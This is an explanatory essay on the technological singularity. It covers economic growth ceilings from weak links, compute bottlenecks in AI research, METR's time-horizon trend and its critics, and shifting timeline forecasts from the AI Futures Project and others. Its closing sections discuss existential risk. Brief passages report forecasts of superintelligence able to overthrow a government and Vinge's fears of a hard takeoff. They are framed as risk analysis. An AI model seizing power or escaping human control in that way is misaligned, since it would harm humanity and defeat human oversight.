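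The formula assumes that nothing else changes, which makes these ceilings too low. If machines did all cognitive work, the people who do it now could move to other jobs. In the extreme case, where they were as productive as the people already in those jobs, output would rise by nearly 80% rather than 19%. In the example with nine tenths of tasks automated, complete reallocation would raise the ceiling from ten times today's output to a hundred times. Some workers, such as lawyers who became electricians, might be less productive than that, so the true ceilings probably lie between these figures.

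### Growth with the last tasks undone

Weak links can also keep growth steady while automation advances. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones combine the idea of weak links with an observation by the economist William Baumol. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become so cheap, while services that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Because of this shift, known as Baumol's cost disease, growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

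In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so the economy approaches full automation but never reaches it. Output grows at a steady exponential rate, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, even as their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero. The same effect can prevent an explosion when machines automate the production of ideas, since research has weak links too.

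In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation produces ideas that speed up further automation. They simulate two futures. In the slower one, machines keep improving relative to people at about the same rate as in American business since 1950. Growth accelerates, but incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at today's growth rate. In the faster one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

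Whether the last few tasks are automated therefore matters enormously in the long run, but it hardly affects the data beforehand. In the slower future, the simulations with and without complete automation are indistinguishable for about 75 years. The historical estimates behind both futures are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated over the decades, which they call a "heroic measurement". If tasks had moved to machines at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, Jones and Tonetti's minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in American business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

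Optimists mostly accept the arithmetic but expect the weak links to disappear sooner. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, argues that automation will come earlier than Jones expects, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. Economic history can't settle the disagreement, because every earlier technology left people with many tasks it couldn't do, and nobody knows whether AI and robots will do the same.

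Weak links are less reassuring when the concern is disaster. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that they "may actually speed up the risks", because damage to a single link can cause great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to total output, but a malicious user could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Would scarce computing stop a software explosion?

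The computing power available for experiments may limit AI research. If extra thinking can't replace experiments, most of the researchers at a company with a million AI researchers and a fixed stock of computers would soon be waiting for results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu add computing to the equation for research, where λ measures the effect of extra effort and φ the effect of existing knowledge. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is above one, a software explosion still requires λ + φ to exceed 1. If it is below one, the available computing limits total research effort, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

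To estimate the elasticity, they studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. During that time, computing became far cheaper relative to wages. If the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, computing can readily replace labour.

| What researchers need | Estimated elasticity | Implication |
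|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | labour can replace it, so an explosion is possible |
| Experiments close in size to the largest models | −0.10, which is not significantly different from zero | labour cannot replace them, so an explosion is very unlikely |

The estimates conflict because the largest models kept growing. A unit of computing became much cheaper, but an experiment on a model as large as the latest ones became more expensive because it needed so many more units. The same spending records therefore look like a switch to a cheaper input in one analysis, while in the other they look like continued dependence on an input that kept getting more expensive.

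Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. For research computing, they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, an assumption they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong.

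The number of experiments researchers can run also depends on how large each one has to be. If they can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. AI that got better at designing small, informative experiments would ease the bottleneck without new chips, though some discoveries may require large models.

METR's findings at Anthropic do not yet settle whether growth could hit a ceiling. Staff there informally report that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, and Cotra's calculation assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing count equally and computing stays fixed, twelve times the labour produces 1.8 times the research effort at an elasticity of substitution of one half, and 3.5 times at an elasticity of one. Cotra's range lies between these two figures. Another tenfold increase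 in labour would make the two cases easier to tell apart, because research effort would rise to only 2.0 times its original level at the lower elasticity but to 11 times at the higher one.

More recent papers widen the list of possible bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes human labour, data, and the computing needed to run experiments, train models, and operate the AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that lets AI do more research on the same chips from progress that reduces the share of research tasks only humans can do. When tasks are hard to substitute for each other, greater efficiency on the automated ones soon stops helping, so an explosion depends heavily on shrinking the human share. The paper leaves shortages of computing for experiments and training to later work.

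### Nordhaus's tests

If a singularity were approaching, there might be signs of it in economic statistics. The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), which divides the economy into information and everything else, such as labour, energy and materials. If producers can readily replace the rest with information, cheap computing can make growth accelerate without limit. But Nordhaus notes that people can't eat what their phones produce, and if information can't readily replace the rest, improvements in computing eventually stop mattering.

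Robin Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which Nordhaus sets the elasticity between information capital and labour at 1.25. Capital improves by 10% a year and the number of workers stays constant. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income and economic growth accelerates, even though the rate of innovation doesn't change. Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and for four of them the American data pointed in the opposite direction. For example, productivity growth should have been speeding up but was slowing down, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, which also reports that Nordhaus concluded there would be no singularity before 2100.

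Nordhaus also tested consumers' behaviour, using 89 categories of American spending from 1929 to 2012. In general, the categories whose prices fell fastest took a smaller share of spending, another example of Baumol's cost disease. The opposite result would have meant faster growth but not a singularity, because shifts in what people buy cannot raise the economy's growth rate above that of its fastest-growing industry.

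The model predicts that capital's share of income should approach 100%. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for American business, that share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would not reach 100% until about 2170, so it is rising as a singularity would imply, but too slowly.

These tests are good evidence that ordinary computers were not causing a singularity. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because Nordhaus measured how well information technology replaced labour when it could do only narrow tasks. A spreadsheet makes an accountant faster, whereas an AI that could do the whole job would replace the accountant. The elasticity might be different once such systems are common, and no data from before 2017 could show that.

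### The economy in 2026

Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that American output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in a year. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37%. These figures may look like the start of an acceleration.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to compare the United States with and without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter, spending on data centres was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 75% of that extra spending went on imports, which do not add to American output. Higher interest rates also discouraged other investment. Furman estimates that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

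Those estimates could be too low. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the model tends to show small responses, partly because its equations reflect calmer times. But even if the estimates were tripled, we would learn little about a ceiling on growth, because the simulation measures the effects of spending on data centres and leaves out what the AI inside them accomplishes.

Evidence of what AI accomplishes has to come from productivity data, which so far offer little. Furman thinks a small gain is beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues on the Federal Reserve Board's staff find that AI's effect on national productivity has been small and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread. They expect large effects eventually. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity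 Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure that excludes gains from working people and equipment harder. That measure rose by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%.

These figures are evidence against the claim that an economic explosion has begun, but they do not show that a ceiling is near. Carollo and colleagues report that most companies still use AI lightly or not at all, and METR measured acceleration inside one AI company. Weak links that strongly limit growth would produce figures like these, but so would the early stages of a technology that few people have learned to use.

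### Walsh's six reasons

Some limits would apply even if every company used AI fully. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, gave six reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would grow exponentially once it surpassed human intelligence. He did not doubt that machines would surpass people, and expected them to do so in 30 or 40 years.

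Two of his reasons apply only to careless versions of the argument. The first is that speed alone does not produce intelligence, as Vinge had already suggested with his example of the dog. The second is that human intelligence is one point on a range that runs from cockroaches upwards, so nothing special need happen when machines pass it. Both points are fair, but a defender of the intelligence explosion can accept them, because the feedback loop only requires machines to be good at AI research.

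Another reason, which Walsh considered among the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. He wrote that deep-learning systems had learned to recognise speech but had done nothing to improve deep learning. That was true in 2016 but no longer is. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%, and METR has since found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic by far more than that.

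Walsh's argument from diminishing returns has held up better. Like Chalmers, he imagines each improvement being half as large as the last, and he concludes that the system would never more than double its intelligence. But gains that halve each time add up to twice the first gain, however large that is. If the first improvement multiplied intelligence by eleven, a gain of ten times the starting level, the series would end at 21 times the starting level.

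Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have undiscovered limits. He compares them to Dunbar's number, an apparent limit of 100 to 250 on the stable relationships a person can maintain, which researchers inferred from the brain sizes and social groups of primates. He admits there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to such a limit, but sees little reason to think it is far below one.

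The last reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between 20 stops by checking every possible order. A computer a million times faster could handle only 24 stops in the same time, because each extra stop multiplies the number of orders by more than 20. Even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with problems like this, and no amount of computing power will solve problems that are mathematically undecidable.

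But real programs use shortcuts instead of checking every order, and they have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. Walsh accepts that AI mostly works this way, but replies that for some problems even good approximate answers are too hard to find. That is true, but people can't find them either. A machine doesn't need to solve these problems to outperform us, any more than a chess program needs to work out every possible game.

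### How high is the ceiling?

In the 1998 debate, the physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A resistive term is a part of the equation that opposes growth more strongly as the quantity gets larger, as air resistance increases when a falling object speeds up. Benford had in mind glitches, failures of power and support, and hostility from the people left behind. He thought those who went through a singularity would still need the rest of humanity's cooperation to have much physical power.

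He is right about the mathematics. The hyperbolic curve that starts at 100 and becomes infinite in year 50 follows the equation dx/dt = 0.0002x². With resistance, it becomes

dx/dt = 0.0002x² × (1 − x/K)

where K is the ceiling. However high K is, x never becomes infinite.

| Ceiling | Halfway to the ceiling | Doubling time at the fastest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | year 51.0 | 14 years |
| 10,000 | year 51.3 | 17 months |
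| 1,000,000 | year 50.0 | 5 days |
| none | – | shrinks to zero in year 50 |

With a ceiling of 1,000, the quantity never grows by more than about 5% a year, and people would have decades to adapt. With a ceiling of a million, it grows about a hundredfold in the year before it reaches half the ceiling, which in practice is hard to distinguish from a singularity.

The main reply to arguments from limits is that a ceiling rules out infinite growth, but makes the future safe or gradual only if it is low. If weak links stopped the economy at ten times today's output, it could still grow as much as it would in 116 years at 2% a year. If that growth took ten years, it would average 26% a year, which no large economy has ever sustained. A machine could also threaten people without causing any explosion in growth.

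There is also no good reason to expect a ceiling on intelligence near the human level. A human brain has to be small enough at birth to fit through the birth canal, it runs on about 20 watts, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals more than two million times slower than light. These biological constraints don't apply to a data centre. Machines now play chess far better than the best people, and in 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had not managed to prove.

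This reply is weak in one respect, since growth could still be slow to reach a high ceiling. In the table, the quantity rises suddenly towards its million-fold ceiling only because its growth is hyperbolic. With exponential growth of 2% a year, it would take more than four centuries to get halfway. For AI, how fast growth nears the ceiling depends on the returns to research and on how well extra labour can replace scarce computing. Estimates of both are too uncertain to rule out either a slow climb or a very fast one.

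## When would transformative AI arrive, and how far can the date be known?

People who ask for the date of the singularity usually want to know both when machines will pass some threshold and what will happen after that. Hanson separated these questions in the 1998 debate, and someone can accept Vinge's answer to one and reject his answer to the other. Davidson made a similar distinction after reading METR's findings about Anthropic, becoming much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

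Forecasters could predict when transformative AI will arrive without knowing what will follow. People on a raft can work out when they will reach a waterfall from the speed of the river, even if they don't know how far the drop is. But they can't do this if the river speeds up towards the edge by an unknown amount. AI development has begun to speed up in this way. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, so the date now depends partly on the same feedback loop that makes the aftermath hard to foresee.

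### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's year

Vinge's 1993 essay expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, a window with four years left. It also listed signs that the time was approaching. Machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving productive work to an ever smaller elite, and even the most radical ideas would quickly become commonplace.

Machines are taking on higher-level work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But Vinge attached no numbers to his symptoms, and an observer in 1960 could have reported most of them too. His best test was the prediction that hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s if the singularity were never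 coming. Clock speeds stalled around 2005, but the computing power of chips kept rising.

Vinge may therefore turn out to be right about the date, though his window was 25 years wide, so he could easily be right by luck. He would still have been wrong about the route, since he thought amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI from scratch.

Kurzweil's 2045 and Vinge's 2030 are forecasts of different events, though they are often compared as rival dates for the same one. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He put the singularity in 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in that year alone to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. Human-level AI in 2029 would confirm his first date but be little evidence about the second, which would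 be far too late if an intelligence explosion followed within a year or two.

### Seventy years after the forecaster's birth

Cynics say forecasters choose such dates because they want to live to see the event. According to the Maes–Garreau law, favourable predictions about future technology tend to fall at the latest date still within the predictor's lifetime. In 1993, Pattie Maes of MIT collected colleagues' public predictions of when people would copy their minds onto computers. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn 70.

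The law failed a larger test. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about the arrival of AI, drawn from a database of 257, and found that the predicted dates ranged from well before to well after the end of the predictor's expected life. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045.

Armstrong and Sotala found that the most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, and that both looked like earlier predictions that had already failed. A person who forecasts an event 20 years away gets almost no feedback. Forecasters today can get feedback sooner by predicting a quantity that somebody will measure within months.

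### A trend that people can check

METR's time horizon is the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it, and the model itself may need only a few minutes.

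The first measurements showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and this long-run figure stayed the same when METR (2026) revised its tasks. Recent doublings have been faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months (110 days) by November 2026. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

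In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 12 hours in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. An informal poll of about a dozen METR staff gave a 68% chance of passing 16 hours by the end of the year and a 29% chance of passing 32.

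The November figure is close to Cotra's January median and well below the March revision. The comparison with the revision is slightly unfair, because the revision concerned the older, easier tasks and came with a warning that METR might be unable to measure such long horizons. Still, extending the trend with a small allowance for acceleration worked well over ten months, though it would not have predicted which mathematical problems the models would solve.

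### When each doubling is a little shorter

Extending a trend works less well when the rate is changing. Suppose the horizon starts at 27 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, would take 6.2 doublings, or 22 months if every doubling takes 3.6 months.

Now suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that the first takes 3.6 months, the second 3.24 and the third 2.92. The time for n doublings is

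T = 3.6 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9)

As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero and T approaches 3.6/0.1, or 36 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years. If each doubling is only 5% shorter than the last, the limit is 3.6/0.05, or 72 months.

| Months until the horizon reaches | Each doubling 10% longer | Constant | Each 5% shorter | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 29 | 22 | 20 | 17 |
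| 200,000 hours (100 working years) | 87 | 46 | 35 | 27 |
| infinity | never | never | 72 | 36 |

The table illustrates how sensitive the dates are and is not a forecast. No real horizon will become infinite, and nobody knows whether the doubling time will keep changing by a fixed percentage.

The date for a working year moves by only five months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, rather than the same time. The blow-up date is much more sensitive. The time until the blow-up halves when the shrinkage rises from 5% to 10% per doubling, and there is no blow-up if the doubling time stays constant. For the hyperbolic curve discussed earlier, a 1% error in the starting size moved the blow-up date by only half a year, but that assumed the forecaster knew the shape of the curve, and an error in the shape moves the date far more.

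Early data would not readily show whether the doubling time was constant or shrinking. After 10.8 months, the time horizon would reach 216 hours if the doubling time stayed constant, and about 280 hours if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. This 30% difference is smaller than the likely measurement errors.

It is unclear whether the doublings are really getting shorter. A fall from 135 days to 110 over roughly four doublings matches a 5% reduction each time, but the match means little because the two figures come from different analyses of different tasks. Davidson also attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, and a new training method can shorten a few doublings without starting a process that shortens all the later ones.

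### What do the hours measure?

METR has warned for most of the year that its tasks are too short to measure the most capable models well. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress at the current pace. Cotra added that METR had often guessed how long the longest tasks take people instead of measuring it. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, but they still describe the capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of their report.

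Errors in the human times affect the level of the trend much more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and for differences between the people METR timed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks are too short and the true trend is steeper. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

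Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models had already passed that range by March 2025. The doublings since then were harder to achieve, so their speed is more impressive than it looks on the chart.

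More serious doubts concern what the tasks leave out, such as work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

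*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's benchmark with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. By Naam's figures, the longest jobs that models complete with an 80% success rate would take a person roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. At the same success rate, METR's trend implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

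An 80% success rate is a harsh standard for real requests. If more than a fifth of them are impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, no model could meet it for tasks of any length. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But it is harder to dismiss Naam's finding that the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. A widening gap between tests and real work would undermine the forecast, while a constant gap would only delay the date.

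It is also uncertain how long a horizon would be enough. Cotra suspects that the measure starts to lose its meaning beyond a few weeks, because people usually divide year-long projects into pieces that take days or weeks. If AI systems could divide work equally well, models that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. By contrast, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would mean that coding was fully automated.

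With doublings fixed at 3.6 months, these disagreements change the 22-month estimate as follows:

| If | the date comes |
|---|---|
| the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than measured | 4 months later |
| the horizon on real work is 33 times shorter | 18 months later |
| three working years are needed instead of one | 6 months later |
| 80 hours are enough | 17 months earlier |

Forecasters can thus predict when a model will reach a given score with fair accuracy, but they do not know which score matters.

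### Forecasts that keep moving

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes the most detailed timelines. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the early predictions and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the forecasters later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the same events would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

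One of the group's milestones is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Neither is the same as transformative AI, because a superhuman researcher might need years to change the world that much.

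*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. One reason was a shorter estimate of the doubling time. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, cut the horizon required for automated coding from three years to one. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic, all the authors expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much.

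Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reached that date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | late 2027 |
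| Extend the growing boost from each extra point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's main model, keeping only the runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The last row needs some care. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Keeping only the runs that match therefore means discarding nearly all of them and trusting the rare combinations of assumptions that happened to produce that speed-up. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. They look for faults in the model without reaching firm conclusions, and say that they published quickly because the subject was urgent.

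The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on information from one company, Anthropic, and some of that information is employees' guesses about their own productivity. METR's report influenced the forecast more than anything else did. If Anthropic's progress this year came partly from a one-off improvement, most of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

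If a forecast already takes all the available evidence into account, nobody should be able to predict whether the next revision will make it earlier or later. The group revised its dates in April, August and November, making them earlier each time, though only slightly in August. Three moves in one direction could easily be chance, but they fit Cotra's complaint of having underestimated AI again and suggest that careful forecasters have been reacting too slowly to the acceleration.

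### 2027 or 2040?

Patel changed position even more sharply. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and then the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues mainly from mathematics, where models went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of inquiry. Patel replies that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, and often value a proof mainly for the ideas it leads to. An AI company just wants a training recipe that works, so it would find a system that tried thousands of combinations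 of known ideas extremely useful.

This is a good argument about what companies want, but it assumes they can cheaply tell when they have found it. A proof checker works almost instantly, whereas some training methods show their value only in large, expensive runs. Designing evaluations is also a normal part of AI research, and METR's staff found no use for the ones that models designed. Patel's conclusion is most plausible for research questions that small experiments can settle.

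Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the median date for full automation at 2040. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil says the disagreement with Kokotajlo is mostly about whether AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of computers. Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

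Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation and a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If such an explosion would bring full automation with it, the chance of full automation is about 10% a year until 2029, and need only be about 4% in each later year to reach a total of 50% by 2040. The median alone doesn't show that, on these figures, full automation is more likely in the next two years than in any two years of the 2030s. This pattern makes sense if the loop is most likely to run away when AI first takes over the research, and less likely to do so later if it has already failed to.

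Others expect more progress in the short term. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the difference between 20% and 50% is not huge, and that society needs a plan in either case.

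### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts about AI can affect when it arrives, because they reach the people who build, fund and regulate it. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the expectation of a technological singularity could disrupt society before any such event occurs. He calls this disruption a "social singularity", meaning that reactions to the expected event have become strong enough to redirect AI development itself, not only to cause protests or delays.

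A forecast of transformative AI could hasten its arrival or delay it. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, a company that expects its rivals to automate research in 2027 has a reason to spend more and hurry. But people who expect to lose their jobs or their freedom may organise against AI, and might slow or stop it, making the forecast wrong. Jedlička imagines a bloc of workers and firms that depend on AI facing a bloc of people whom it has pushed aside, with different results in America, Europe and China.

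Jedlička has less historical evidence for the self-defeating case. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines two decades later, but neither movement delayed mechanisation for long. Both were also reacting to machines already in use, not to a prediction. Jedlička presents these cases as aids to thought and gives no probabilities. The skilled professionals whom AI threatens may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also accepts that such upheavals are hard to foresee, even for the people who take part in them. If so, better benchmarks could reduce the technical uncertainty about the date without making resistance any easier to predict.

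The effect also makes it harder to judge the forecasters later. Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they call for such a slowdown. If 2027 passed without such an AI, that alone would not show that the prediction was wrong. It could still have been correct if governments had heeded the call, but not if research had run short of computing power.

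## Does an unpredictable future mean an existential risk?

People who want AI companies to slow down mostly fear what will follow superhuman AI, whenever it arrives. One reason for that fear is the event-horizon argument, which holds that if nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do, nobody can steer events, and that such a large change threatens humanity's survival when nobody is steering it.

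### What Vinge feared

In the 1993 essay, Vinge named physical extinction as one possibility but thought it might not be the scariest. He asked readers to think of how people treat animals. Superhuman minds might still need components of roughly human ability, and some of these might be very like people, but so single-minded that they would be put in a mental hospital today. He did not expect built-in rules to help, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

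In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished two ways of reaching the singularity. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may argue about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but called a hard one a "Very Bad Thing". A hard takeoff might begin with an innocent experiment, a marketing coup or "the chaotic climax of a military arms race".

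Vinge thought banning research was futile. He preferred to amplify human intelligence, so that researchers could keep up with events as the runaway approached. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" from evolution, whereas people could design machines without it. Vinge accepted that this was a danger, and suggested keeping as much of the research public as possible and sharing its benefits widely.

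Vinge thought that either a hard or a soft takeoff would lead to a world intrinsically less knowable than the one before it. He feared a hard takeoff more because of its speed and lack of warning, so unknowability was not what made it dangerous in his view.

### Ignorance favours neither doom nor bliss

If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to expect either extinction or a golden age. Some people deal with ignorance by treating every possibility as equally likely, but the result then depends on how they list the possibilities. Someone who lists "humanity dies out" and "humanity survives" gets a 50% chance of extinction, while someone who lists one way of dying out and nine ways of surviving gets 10%. A person who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer either list.

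A cautious person might reply that people who know nothing should avoid the worst possible result. That rule gives no advice here, because humanity could also die out without ever building superhuman machines. Vinge's 2005 talk called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon", partly because people are their own worst enemies in the short term and all live in one very small place. Anyone who prefers to wait has to judge that waiting is safer, and that takes some knowledge of what lies past the horizon. (As Bostrom noted in 1998, strong unpredictability removes every reason to steer.)

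Weak unpredictability gives a better reason to think that an uncertain future is dangerous. Suppose the results of some change follow a bell curve centred on today's level of welfare, and that humanity cannot recover from anything more than three standard deviations below the centre. The chance of such a disaster is about 0.13%. If the change is harder to predict and the standard deviation doubles, the same disaster is only one and a half of the new standard deviations below the centre, and its chance rises to 6.7%, about fifty times as high. An extremely good result becomes more likely by the same factor, but that does not cancel the risk of extinction.

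However, arguing from unpredictability to danger requires a good deal of knowledge about the possible results. If the change also improves the average result by three of the original standard deviations, the chance of disaster falls back to 0.13%, even with the wider spread. Writers on AI have mostly argued that good outcomes are rare, that mistakes would be permanent, or that events would move too fast for human institutions.

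### Are human values a small target?

Yudkowsky has long argued that nearly all possible futures would be worthless by human standards. In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile," he imagined minds that share almost every human value but lack boredom. Such minds might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. He later compared a set of goals that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person they meant to call.

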